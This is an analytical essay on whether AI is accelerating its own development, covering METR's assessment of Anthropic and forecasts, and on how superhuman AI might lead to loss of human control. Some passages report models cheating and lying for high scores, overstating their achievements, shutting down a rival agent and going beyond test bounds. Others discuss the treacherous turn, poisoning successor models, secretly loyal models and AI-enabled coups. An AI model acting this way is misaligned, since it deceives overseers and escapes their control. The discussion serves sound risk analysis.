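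Spurts can also end because some kinds of software have little room to improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, even a perfect version would only be twice as fast. METR saw a similar pattern when it had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

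To tell a spurt from an explosion, an observer would need to know which parts of the work AI was improving, because the early curve alone isn't enough.

Measuring one company at a time could instead underestimate the feedback loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several organisations that learn from one another's improvements. In this model, the group can accelerate even if each member's own loop is too weak to do so alone.

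### How hardware could reopen the loop

Most of these obstacles depend on the supply of chips staying the same. If it grows, a stalled loop can restart. In the table's first column, the ceiling on research effort is 2 because compute is fixed, and ten times as much compute would raise it to 20. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the world's total stock of compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, with people doing nearly all the work. A software explosion lasting a year would therefore not be limited to the chips available at its start.

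AI could add to that growth. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two feedback loops in hardware alongside the one in software. In the first, AI takes over the research at companies that design chips and the machines that make them. The better chips then run more and better AI researchers. In the second, AI and robots build and run the factories, including the mining and transport that supply them. Forethought gives these estimates, which it calls very rough:

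| Loop | Main delay | Probability that the loop accelerates by itself | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model (about 3 months) | 50% | 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | Adapting factories and making the new chips (many months) | 65% | 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Building new factories (years) | 80% | 10^5-fold with energy captured on Earth |

The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate, because robots that can build every part of the supply chain can also build more robots. Doubling the number of robots can therefore double the number they produce, and any improvement in their design pushes the return above one for one. Scarce minerals could pull it back down, although in the past innovation has more than made up for such shortages. With all three loops running together, Forethought puts the probability of acceleration at about 90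 per cent, leaving aside regulation, war and other human obstacles. Those obstacles could matter a lot, because the process needs mines, power stations and planning permission.

Forethought describes three ways this might go. In the gradual version, the feedback loops in software and chip design are too weak to accelerate progress, which starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace. It speeds up only as robots expand the industrial base, but eventually becomes extremely fast. In the bumpy version, a burst of software progress slows down after roughly a thousandfold gain, and the hardware loops take over later. In the rapid version, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI can then shorten the delays in chipmaking, so the hardware loops take over before anyone notices a slowdown.

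An intelligence explosion that stalls and later resumes is the kind most likely to surprise people. Once software progress had stalled, sceptics could fairly say that the explosion had ended, and they might be right for several years.

Revenue can also drive a feedback loop. Better AI brings in more revenue, which its owners can spend on chips that make it better still. This already happens inside individual companies, although Cunningham and colleagues point out that investors still provide most of the funding. The loop needs only sales and a supply of chips, so it can work even if AI contributes nothing to AI research.

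Davidson and colleagues model this loop for automated research and the wider economy together. Growth becomes explosive if each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. In their simplest model, automating 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector would be enough to reach that point, and automating 8 per cent would double long-run growth. A task in hardware research counts about ten times as much towards the threshold as a task in producing ordinary goods, because returns to research have diminished much less in hardware than elsewhere.

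The 13 per cent figure depends on the model's disputed assumption that σ is 1, which means abundant AI labour can always make up, at least partly, for the tasks that only people can do. Davidson and colleagues think bottlenecks from such tasks are in fact important. With σ below 1, extra AI workers would add less and less, and growth would trail off unless AI kept taking over new tasks quickly enough.

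If the feedback is only just past the threshold for explosive growth, that growth may still be many decades away. In one of their calculations, full automation of software research and a small amount of automation elsewhere produce singular growth within six years, but it leaves out the bottlenecks. Developers also have to turn the money into buildings and electricity. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

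## Evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development

Discussions of whether AI is speeding up AI research tend to mix up four claims:

- AI writes most of the code at AI companies.
- AI makes researchers more productive.
- AI models are improving faster than before.
- AI progress is now self-sustaining, so it would keep accelerating with no more staff or chips.

None of these guarantees the next. AI could write nearly all of a laboratory's code without making its researchers more productive, if they spent the time saved checking it. More productive researchers might only keep progress steady, because ideas get harder to find. And AI's help could make models improve faster for a while but be too weak to keep the acceleration going.

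### Code and research tasks at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic put the September figure at over 90 per cent.

Output per engineer has grown too. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The filing puts the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level. The two figures may not count code in the same way, but at face value they imply a more than fivefold rise within months, far more than any other sign of faster research suggests. Anthropic says even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its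 quality.

Code output may still be evidence of how research is changing. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all agree with him, starts from the case where each line of code needs a fixed amount of other work. If engineers used to spend half their time on code, even instant coding could then only double their output. An eightfold rise means they are using code differently, perhaps to try out ideas they would once have thought through or dropped. That may not lead to many more discoveries. One participant in the online discussion of Kwa's argument reported testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

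Anthropic also has an index that covers whole research tasks, using a scale devised by Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale. At level 3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", which means it does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5 it needs no human involvement. In August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

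Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and grouped them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. The obvious weakness of this method is that Claude models both did the work and graded it. The share of tasks that Claude leads may also overstate its contribution to progress, since those tasks could be the ones that matter least.

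If Claude did the 26 per cent of tasks instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go roughly 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, the 64 per cent or so of tasks at level 3, which people still direct closely, would also have to go 1.6 times as fast. Almost half of the time saved would then come from level 3 tasks, even on the generous assumption that the 26 per cent take no time at all.

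### What researchers report about themselves

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, on the same kinds of project. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. By October, staff estimated that they produced about twelve times as much with the best internal model, double the multiple they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

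These numbers come from quick opinion polls. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what the March question was and how long people had spent answering it. The October figure comes from informal votes on Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regards them as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

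Developers can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the results. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The slowdown itself is out of date because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, but people may be no better now at judging their own speed.

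### Tests of research ability

AI does very well on tests with a fixed goal, which don't depend on anyone's impressions. In Anthropic's test of speeding up a small training program, Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

Anthropic also had agents work on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

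The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it. There is less evidence that AI can make such choices well. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a detour, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A Claude judge that could see how each session ended rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. Because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher went wrong, the test shows improvement between models but not that Claude has better judgement than people.

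Epoch AI set two models a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published on 7 October 2026. They had to invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers, which they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their achievements in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

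In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, and researchers may judge others' answers to their own questions strictly. Still, the agents failed at the part of the work that has no score. Chan and colleagues add that even GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

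Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. It says most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that this is the kind of work Claude now does best. If so, AI could speed up research a great deal without inventing anything as important as the transformer. Finding out whether it has requires looking at how fast the models are improving.

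### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

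The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On Epoch's index, each tenfold increase in training compute has added about 15 points, so doubling the yearly rise from 15 points to 30 is like going from tenfold to hundredfold yearly growth in effective compute.

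The result depends on how METR does the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the results for public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in the rate, but argues that the unreleased internal models rule this out.

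METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and that guess is right, then without AI's help Anthropic would now be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

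Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public version leaves out key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could help other developers go faster. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, McCandlish admits that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says publishing the details "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster".

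The reason is plausible, but an earlier episode shows how readers can be misled when a company decides how much to publish. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report of August described the speed-up from AI as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but anyone who took it to mean a factor of 1.3 would have been badly misled.

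### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

A second company's data also show a sudden acceleration. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the pretraining loss of its models over several years. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from compute and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

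Kaplan's figures for the Claude Sonnet models show that capability can rise with little change in loss, so a sevenfold change in this measure doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are gaining capability seven times as fast. The record also doesn't isolate AI's contribution, which OpenAI ranks behind its long-term research and its investment in compute. But the record does make it less likely that the acceleration at Anthropic comes only from the way METR measured it.

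### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried in September 2026 to calculate how close AI research was to self-sustaining acceleration. They measured AI's ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which one point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Acceleration sustains itself in their model if:

returns to research effort × growth in research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

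Cunningham and colleagues set the returns, *r* in the growth equation, at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. They estimate the last term at 6.5 from the relationship between models' scores and their training compute. This means 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, or 4.5 points per doubling. Research effort therefore has to grow by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent, for each point.

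When *r* is 1, progress stays at the same speed only if research effort doubles each time efficiency doubles. Each doubling of efficiency makes the AI 4.5 points better. If that improvement more than doubles the research a laboratory gets done, progress speeds up with no other help.

To see how much AI has added to productivity, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. If staff are now four times as productive, as they said in the March poll, the gain averages about 9 per cent per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over those 16 points.

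The threshold is uncertain because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The table uses alternative estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite and keeps the other inputs the same.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | *r* | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
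| 3-fold (the value they use) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 2.10 | 7% |

With the last estimate, 9 per cent per point would already be enough. The growth of research effort is also uncertain, because the threefold figure is based on staff numbers and chips and leaves out the growing use of AI to do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing faster than threefold, *r* is lower and the threshold is higher.

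The 6.5 figure depends on the assumption that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score as much as doubling compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest algorithmic gains depend on scale, which casts doubt on this assumption.

The fourfold gain in productivity is the weakest input, because it is an opinion and comes from a poll about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. Researchers who produce four times as much may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments, in which case research effort has grown less than fourfold. These problems suggest that 9 per cent is too high. But the recent gain per point could be above the average. If the first eight points made staff 1.5 times as productive and the next eight raised that to four times, the recent gain would be about 12 per cent per point.

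Later polls may have moved the result further. In October, staff said the best internal model made them twice as productive as Mythos 5 had. Taken literally, that would meet the threshold if the newer model scored less than 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5, but votes on Slack are weak evidence for that conclusion. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. The calibration is more useful for showing what companies need to measure than as evidence that the loop is still too weak.

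### What would reveal a loop that feeds itself

METR's finding that the pace doubled over a year is compatible with a speed-up that has already begun to fade. Suppose research effort and algorithmic efficiency are both tripling every year when AI tools suddenly quadruple research effort, and nothing else changes. In the growth equation with λ and β both at 1, algorithms then make exactly two years' progress, at the old pace, in the first year. But the speed-up fades during that year because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. The pace is four times the old one at first, 1.8 times after six months and 1.3 times after a year. In the second year, algorithms make only 1.2 years' progress.

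The informative measurement is therefore how the pace of research changes after it has risen. If it falls back or settles at a new level, the speed-up was a one-off. If it keeps rising, AI's contribution may be growing with each new model, but more staff and chips could have the same effect. For example, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time in August 2026. Doubling that number by buying chips would speed up research without showing that the feedback loop sustains itself.

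The clearest test would be for a laboratory to develop several models in a row with the same staff and chips. Suppose the first gain of ten index points took six months. AI's own improvement would be driving the acceleration if the next two gains took five and four months, but not if they took seven and nine. No company is likely to try this while its competitors keep expanding.

A randomised trial inside a laboratory would be easier. The laboratory would give some teams the newest model and others the previous one, with equal compute, and compare how much each team improved its training methods rather than how much code it wrote. If every new model added at least 15 per cent to that improvement per index point, or whatever the threshold turned out to be, the loop would be strong enough to sustain itself, though it could still stall later if AI ran out of things it was good at improving.

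Companies could also publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents. METR saw Anthropic's records of algorithmic efficiency and of spending on AI agents, but its public assessment leaves out the estimates of algorithmic progress. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within the next twelve months, but it isn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

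### Forecasts

In August 2025 METR published a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, in which forecasters estimated the chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert put it at 20 per cent, and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, put it at 8 per cent. Fifteen months later, METR estimated that one company's pace of progress had already doubled, and said it would not be surprised if the pace had in fact tripled. The forecasts now look too low, although a tripling at a single company might not have met the study's criteria.

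Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, wrote in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance of an AI system "powerful enough that it could autonomously build its own successor" by the end of 2028. The forecast is about autonomy, so it could come true without an intelligence explosion.

Some forecasters extrapolate from Anthropic's automation index, which rose from less than 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Progress may be slower than the trend implies, because the tasks that people still lead are probably the hardest for AI. Tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that some of them are much harder than the tasks AI already leads.

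The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced on 13 November 2026 that he had changed his mind about when superintelligence would arrive. Earlier in the year, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

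A major reason Patel changed his mind was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. That is evidence of speed, but a narrow acceleration would also show up early in mathematics, so the progress there is compatible with Erdil's later date for full automation.

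## From superhuman AI to a permanent loss of human control

Patel expects AI to surpass the best experts in every field by 2030, but this would not necessarily be a disaster. According to *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of worries about AI, the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted a singularity in 2045 and looked forward to it. Vinge, who expected similar machines, warned that humanity might become extinct if nobody could prevent or confine them.

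Superhuman AI leads to a permanent loss of human control only if four more things are true:

1. The AI's goals differ from the ones its developers intended.
2. Those goals give it reasons to gain power and resist shutdown.
3. It can prevail if people try to stop it.
4. People cannot undo the result later.

The first two are unnecessary if the AI obeys somebody who wants to rule.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated probabilities for a similar chain of steps in a 2021 report, which he summarises in *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*. Each figure is his probability that the step happens by 2070, given the steps above it.

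| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically at an advanced level | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building it without unintended power-seeking is much harder than building a flawed version that still looks useful | 40% |
| Some of the flawed systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% |
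| The outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5 per cent, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The last four steps multiply to about 10 per cent, so on these figures powerful AI would usually not end in catastrophe even if people had strong reasons to build it. The numbers are personal judgements. Carlsmith was fairly sure that permanent human disempowerment would be a catastrophe, but much less sure that AI would be hard to align or able to take control from humans.

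### The case for unintended goals

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* supports the first premise with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding ways to achieve a goal, so a more intelligent AI pursues its goal more effectively, but its goal isn't necessarily kinder. His best-known example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might understand that people object to what it is doing and still have no reason to stop.

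Bostrom supports the second premise with *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AIs with very different final goals would pursue the same intermediate ones. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips, prove theorems or cure malaria will make more progress if it keeps running, keeps its present goal, becomes more intelligent and acquires resources. A misaligned AI therefore has a reason to behave well while it is weak, since people would otherwise correct it or turn it off. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops cooperating because people can no longer stop it the *treacherous turn*. If he is right, years of good behaviour by a weak AI are poor evidence of what it will do once it is strong enough.

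Orthogonality shows only that a highly intelligent AI could have dangerous goals, and instrumental convergence applies only to AI with ambitious, lasting goals. A chess program tries to win but doesn't resist being switched off, because it chooses its moves based only on the board. An AI that cared only about finishing its current task within the hour would have little use for a vast number of power stations. The risk therefore depends largely on what kind of goals training produces.

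In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares stress that developers do not write goals into a model. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its behaviour scores well, and nobody knows what in the model produces that behaviour. They argue that evolution shows what to expect. It selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but produced people who enjoy sweet food and sex, and who invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. An AI trained to be helpful could likewise end up wanting things that merely coincided with helpfulness during training, and with more power it would find other ways to get them.

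Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI would kill people because it had other uses for the matter and energy they depend on, and to stop them from building a rival superintelligence, not because it hated them. They say they can't predict how it would win, just as someone who plays the best chess program can't predict its moves but can be confident of losing. They also argue that engineers would have only one attempt at controlling it. Every method of control will have been tried only on AIs too weak to take over, and must then work on the first one that is strong enough, much as a space probe must work after launch, when nobody can repair it. They conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

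The evolutionary analogy cannot support that strong a conclusion. Developers, unlike evolution, can test a model in any situation they can devise and then retrain it to correct it. Evolution also did not fail completely, since most people still want children. The analogy makes some mismatch between training and goals likely, but the results of a partial mismatch could vary widely. An AI that cared about people even slightly might leave them the Earth, since it would give up little by doing so. But an AI with unlimited power and almost the right goals could still do great harm where those goals were wrong.

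Present models provide some direct evidence. In his lectures of November 2026, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano argues that training produces models that want high scores, and that they increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which several Claude agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, and Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. Models from several companies have also gone beyond the bounds of their tests and into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such cases.

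None of this shows a lasting ambition to rule. A model that cheats to pass a test may have no goal that outlasts the test. Some Anthropic researchers had models attempt the same problems repeatedly, and found that errors became more scattered on harder tasks. They predict that AI will sometimes cause something like an industrial accident, but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Kinne (2026) objects in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* that the method requires tasks with a known right answer, so it can't assess a model's conduct in open-ended work. Also, tasks that are hard for today's models will be easy for later ones, and the study found more consistent errors on easier tasks. The result is therefore mildly reassuring about the models tested, but much less so about a superintelligence.

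### What speed adds

All these arguments would apply even if AI took fifty years to become superhuman. An intelligence explosion increases the danger mainly because it leaves fewer chances to notice and correct mistakes.

Ord expects self-improvement to speed up the work that creates risk more than the work that reduces it, such as safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's efforts to understand what is happening. It would also make each new model a bigger jump from the last. When models improve in small steps, their flaws tend to show up first in systems too weak to do lasting damage. If three years of progress happened in four months, there might be no intermediate model to learn from.

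Flaws could also pass from one model to the next. An AI that does AI research writes training tasks, filters data and designs the programs that grade its successor. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could use this position to "poison" later systems, and Ord notes that a single misaligned system could corrupt all its successors. People might not notice the corruption, because they lose expertise as they do less of the work. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano predicts that large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for people to follow, which would leave them relying on AI to check AI.

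However, a misaligned AI would face its own alignment problem in building a more powerful successor. If its developers can't reliably give a model the goals they intend, the AI may not be able to either, and a successor with different goals would threaten both the AI and its developers. An AI that understood this might hold back from building one, or even warn people. This isn't a reliable safeguard, because the AI might be better than people at solving alignment, or might care only about its current task.

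### One project or many

Speed also affects who ends up in control, because it can turn a small lead into a large one. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence could transform the world very quickly, and Hanson thought the world economy might come to double every month or so. They disagreed mainly about *locality*, meaning whether the gains would stay inside one project or spread through many.

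Yudkowsky thought that a single AI, perhaps built by a small team, could pass a threshold and then outgrow the rest of the world put together. He argued that human and chimpanzee brains differ only slightly, yet humans ended up with all the power. He also argued that improvements to one AI's design might be useless to an AI built differently, and that an AI that could do everything itself would have little reason to trade.

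Hanson replied that innovation comes mostly from many small improvements made in many places. Firms copy or buy these improvements and hire the people who made them. He also thought that an AI's abilities would depend more on the amount of knowledge it contained than on clever design, and that no small team could assemble that much knowledge alone. The farming and industrial revolutions greatly sped up growth, but neither let one village or factory take over the world.

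Hanson was right that leading AI would not come from a small project in a basement. Leading models take vast amounts of text, money and hardware. Even the largest algorithmic advances spread, as the transformer did when Google published it and competitors adopted it. But Yudkowsky was right that general-purpose systems would overtake programs filled with hand-entered knowledge. Only a few companies build the best general-purpose systems, and they now publish much less than they did.

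Rivals are currently only months behind. Edwards and Emberson (cited by Chan and colleagues) estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes his company's recent lead as "several-month" in a reply reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Comparisons of public models may understate the gap. Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, and The Indian Express reports that between July and October Anthropic finished training three more that it had not released.

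A four-month lead matters more when progress is faster. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, research becomes ten times faster over about 17 months. Suppose a rival follows the same path four months later. When the rival starts, the leader's software is 1.8 times as efficient as the rival's. Six months later the ratio is 2.6, and when the leader reaches month 17, it is 17. The rival is still four months behind, but the leader can now do 17 times as much AI work with the same number of chips. If progress had stayed at its original pace, the ratio would have stayed below two.

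Rivals might fall further behind if the leader kept its methods secret, or catch up if they copied them. Christiano, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks there is a good chance that a very powerful AI, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen if a company delayed using it for safety's sake. Theft would make it harder for one project to dominate, but it would also put dangerous AI in more hands and take away the time a careful leader had hoped to use.

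Even a large technical lead does not necessarily give a decisive strategic advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders and public had little desire for another war. Bostrom argues that an AI might have fewer such inhibitions, since it would not have to persuade voters or hold a divided government together. This is plausible for an AI with a single fixed goal. Still, for a four-month lead in software to be decisive, it would have to give its holder far more power over rivals than the United States gained from its four-year nuclear monopoly.

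### People who use AI to seize power

A lead could be just as dangerous if humans held it. Chan and colleagues describe how a state might turn a modest advantage in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and how rivals who fear this could attack first. Inside a country, people with secret access to the best AI could use it to persuade or manipulate key officials.

More fundamentally, rulers would need fewer people. A coup normally depends on soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep the state running. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed within days, partly because special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems did that work, there would be no soldiers or officials to refuse. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this possibility in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They are particularly concerned about secret loyalties.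 Someone at an AI company could train a model to appear law-abiding while serving one person, and the model could then pass that loyalty on to its successors.

Such a regime could last much longer than past dictatorships, which have often ended when the dictator died or the army changed sides. AI guards and administrators would not die, and they would not change sides if they were aligned with the dictator. A dictator whose AI was misaligned might soon lose power to it, so this route depends on people solving the alignment problem, which the other route assumes they will fail to solve. Better methods of controlling AI would therefore reduce the danger from the AI itself but could increase the danger from whoever gives it orders, unless courts, legislatures and staff could check those orders.

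### Whether superhuman AI could prevail

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this picture in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy as electricity did, over decades and under human control. One of their main arguments is that intelligence is different from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. The cleverest people do not run the world, and an AI has no army or bank account unless people provide them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will first require AI to prove itself where less is at stake. They also predict that AI will not do much better than teams of trained people using ordinary software at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

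Chan and colleagues calculate that one company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, so a superintelligence is better compared to a country than to one clever person. Christiano, in his second lecture, lists ways such a workforce could gain power, including hacking, politics, robots and new weapons. People are already giving AI access quickly in at least one important place. Anthropic lets AI write most of its code, even though its models still cheat on some tests. Competition makes it hard to wait for proof that AI is reliable. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano points out that it is also risky not to use AI when rival companies and nations do.

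This answers the claim that intelligence can't become power, but it doesn't show that it always does. An AI that was superb at breaking into computers but poor at politics could do a lot of damage without being able to govern.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that physical and social processes limit how fast AI can change the world. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Drug trials, construction and regulation will not speed up just because software improves. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly complains that predictions of catastrophe assume a frictionless world, and adds that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. Chan and colleagues concede that such delays could limit even a superhuman AI.

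Slow adoption of AI across the economy would do more to prevent rapid economic growth than to prevent a takeover. An AI might need to control only the leading laboratories, the data centres and a few military or communications networks, and the laboratories have adopted AI quickly. It could also cooperate for years while people built the robots and power stations it needed. But until machines could run the whole supply chain, killing everyone would cut off the AI's electricity and spare parts. The frictions that Narayanan and Kapoor describe therefore make sudden extinction less likely than a takeover in which people survive for some time, and they give people more time to notice and respond.

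Several AIs of similar strength might keep one another in check, as Hanson's view suggests, because each would have reasons to stop another from seizing power. This protects people only if the AIs' interests differ and at least some of them side with people. Copies of one model would probably share its flaws, and models from different companies might too, because the companies train them in similar ways. Rival AIs could also make a deal that excludes people. Rivalry between European empires, for example, did not protect the peoples they colonised. Having diverse AIs still helps, because a conspiracy among many systems is harder to arrange and easier to detect than a decision by one. Diversity gives the most protection when people can verify that some of the systems are trustworthy.

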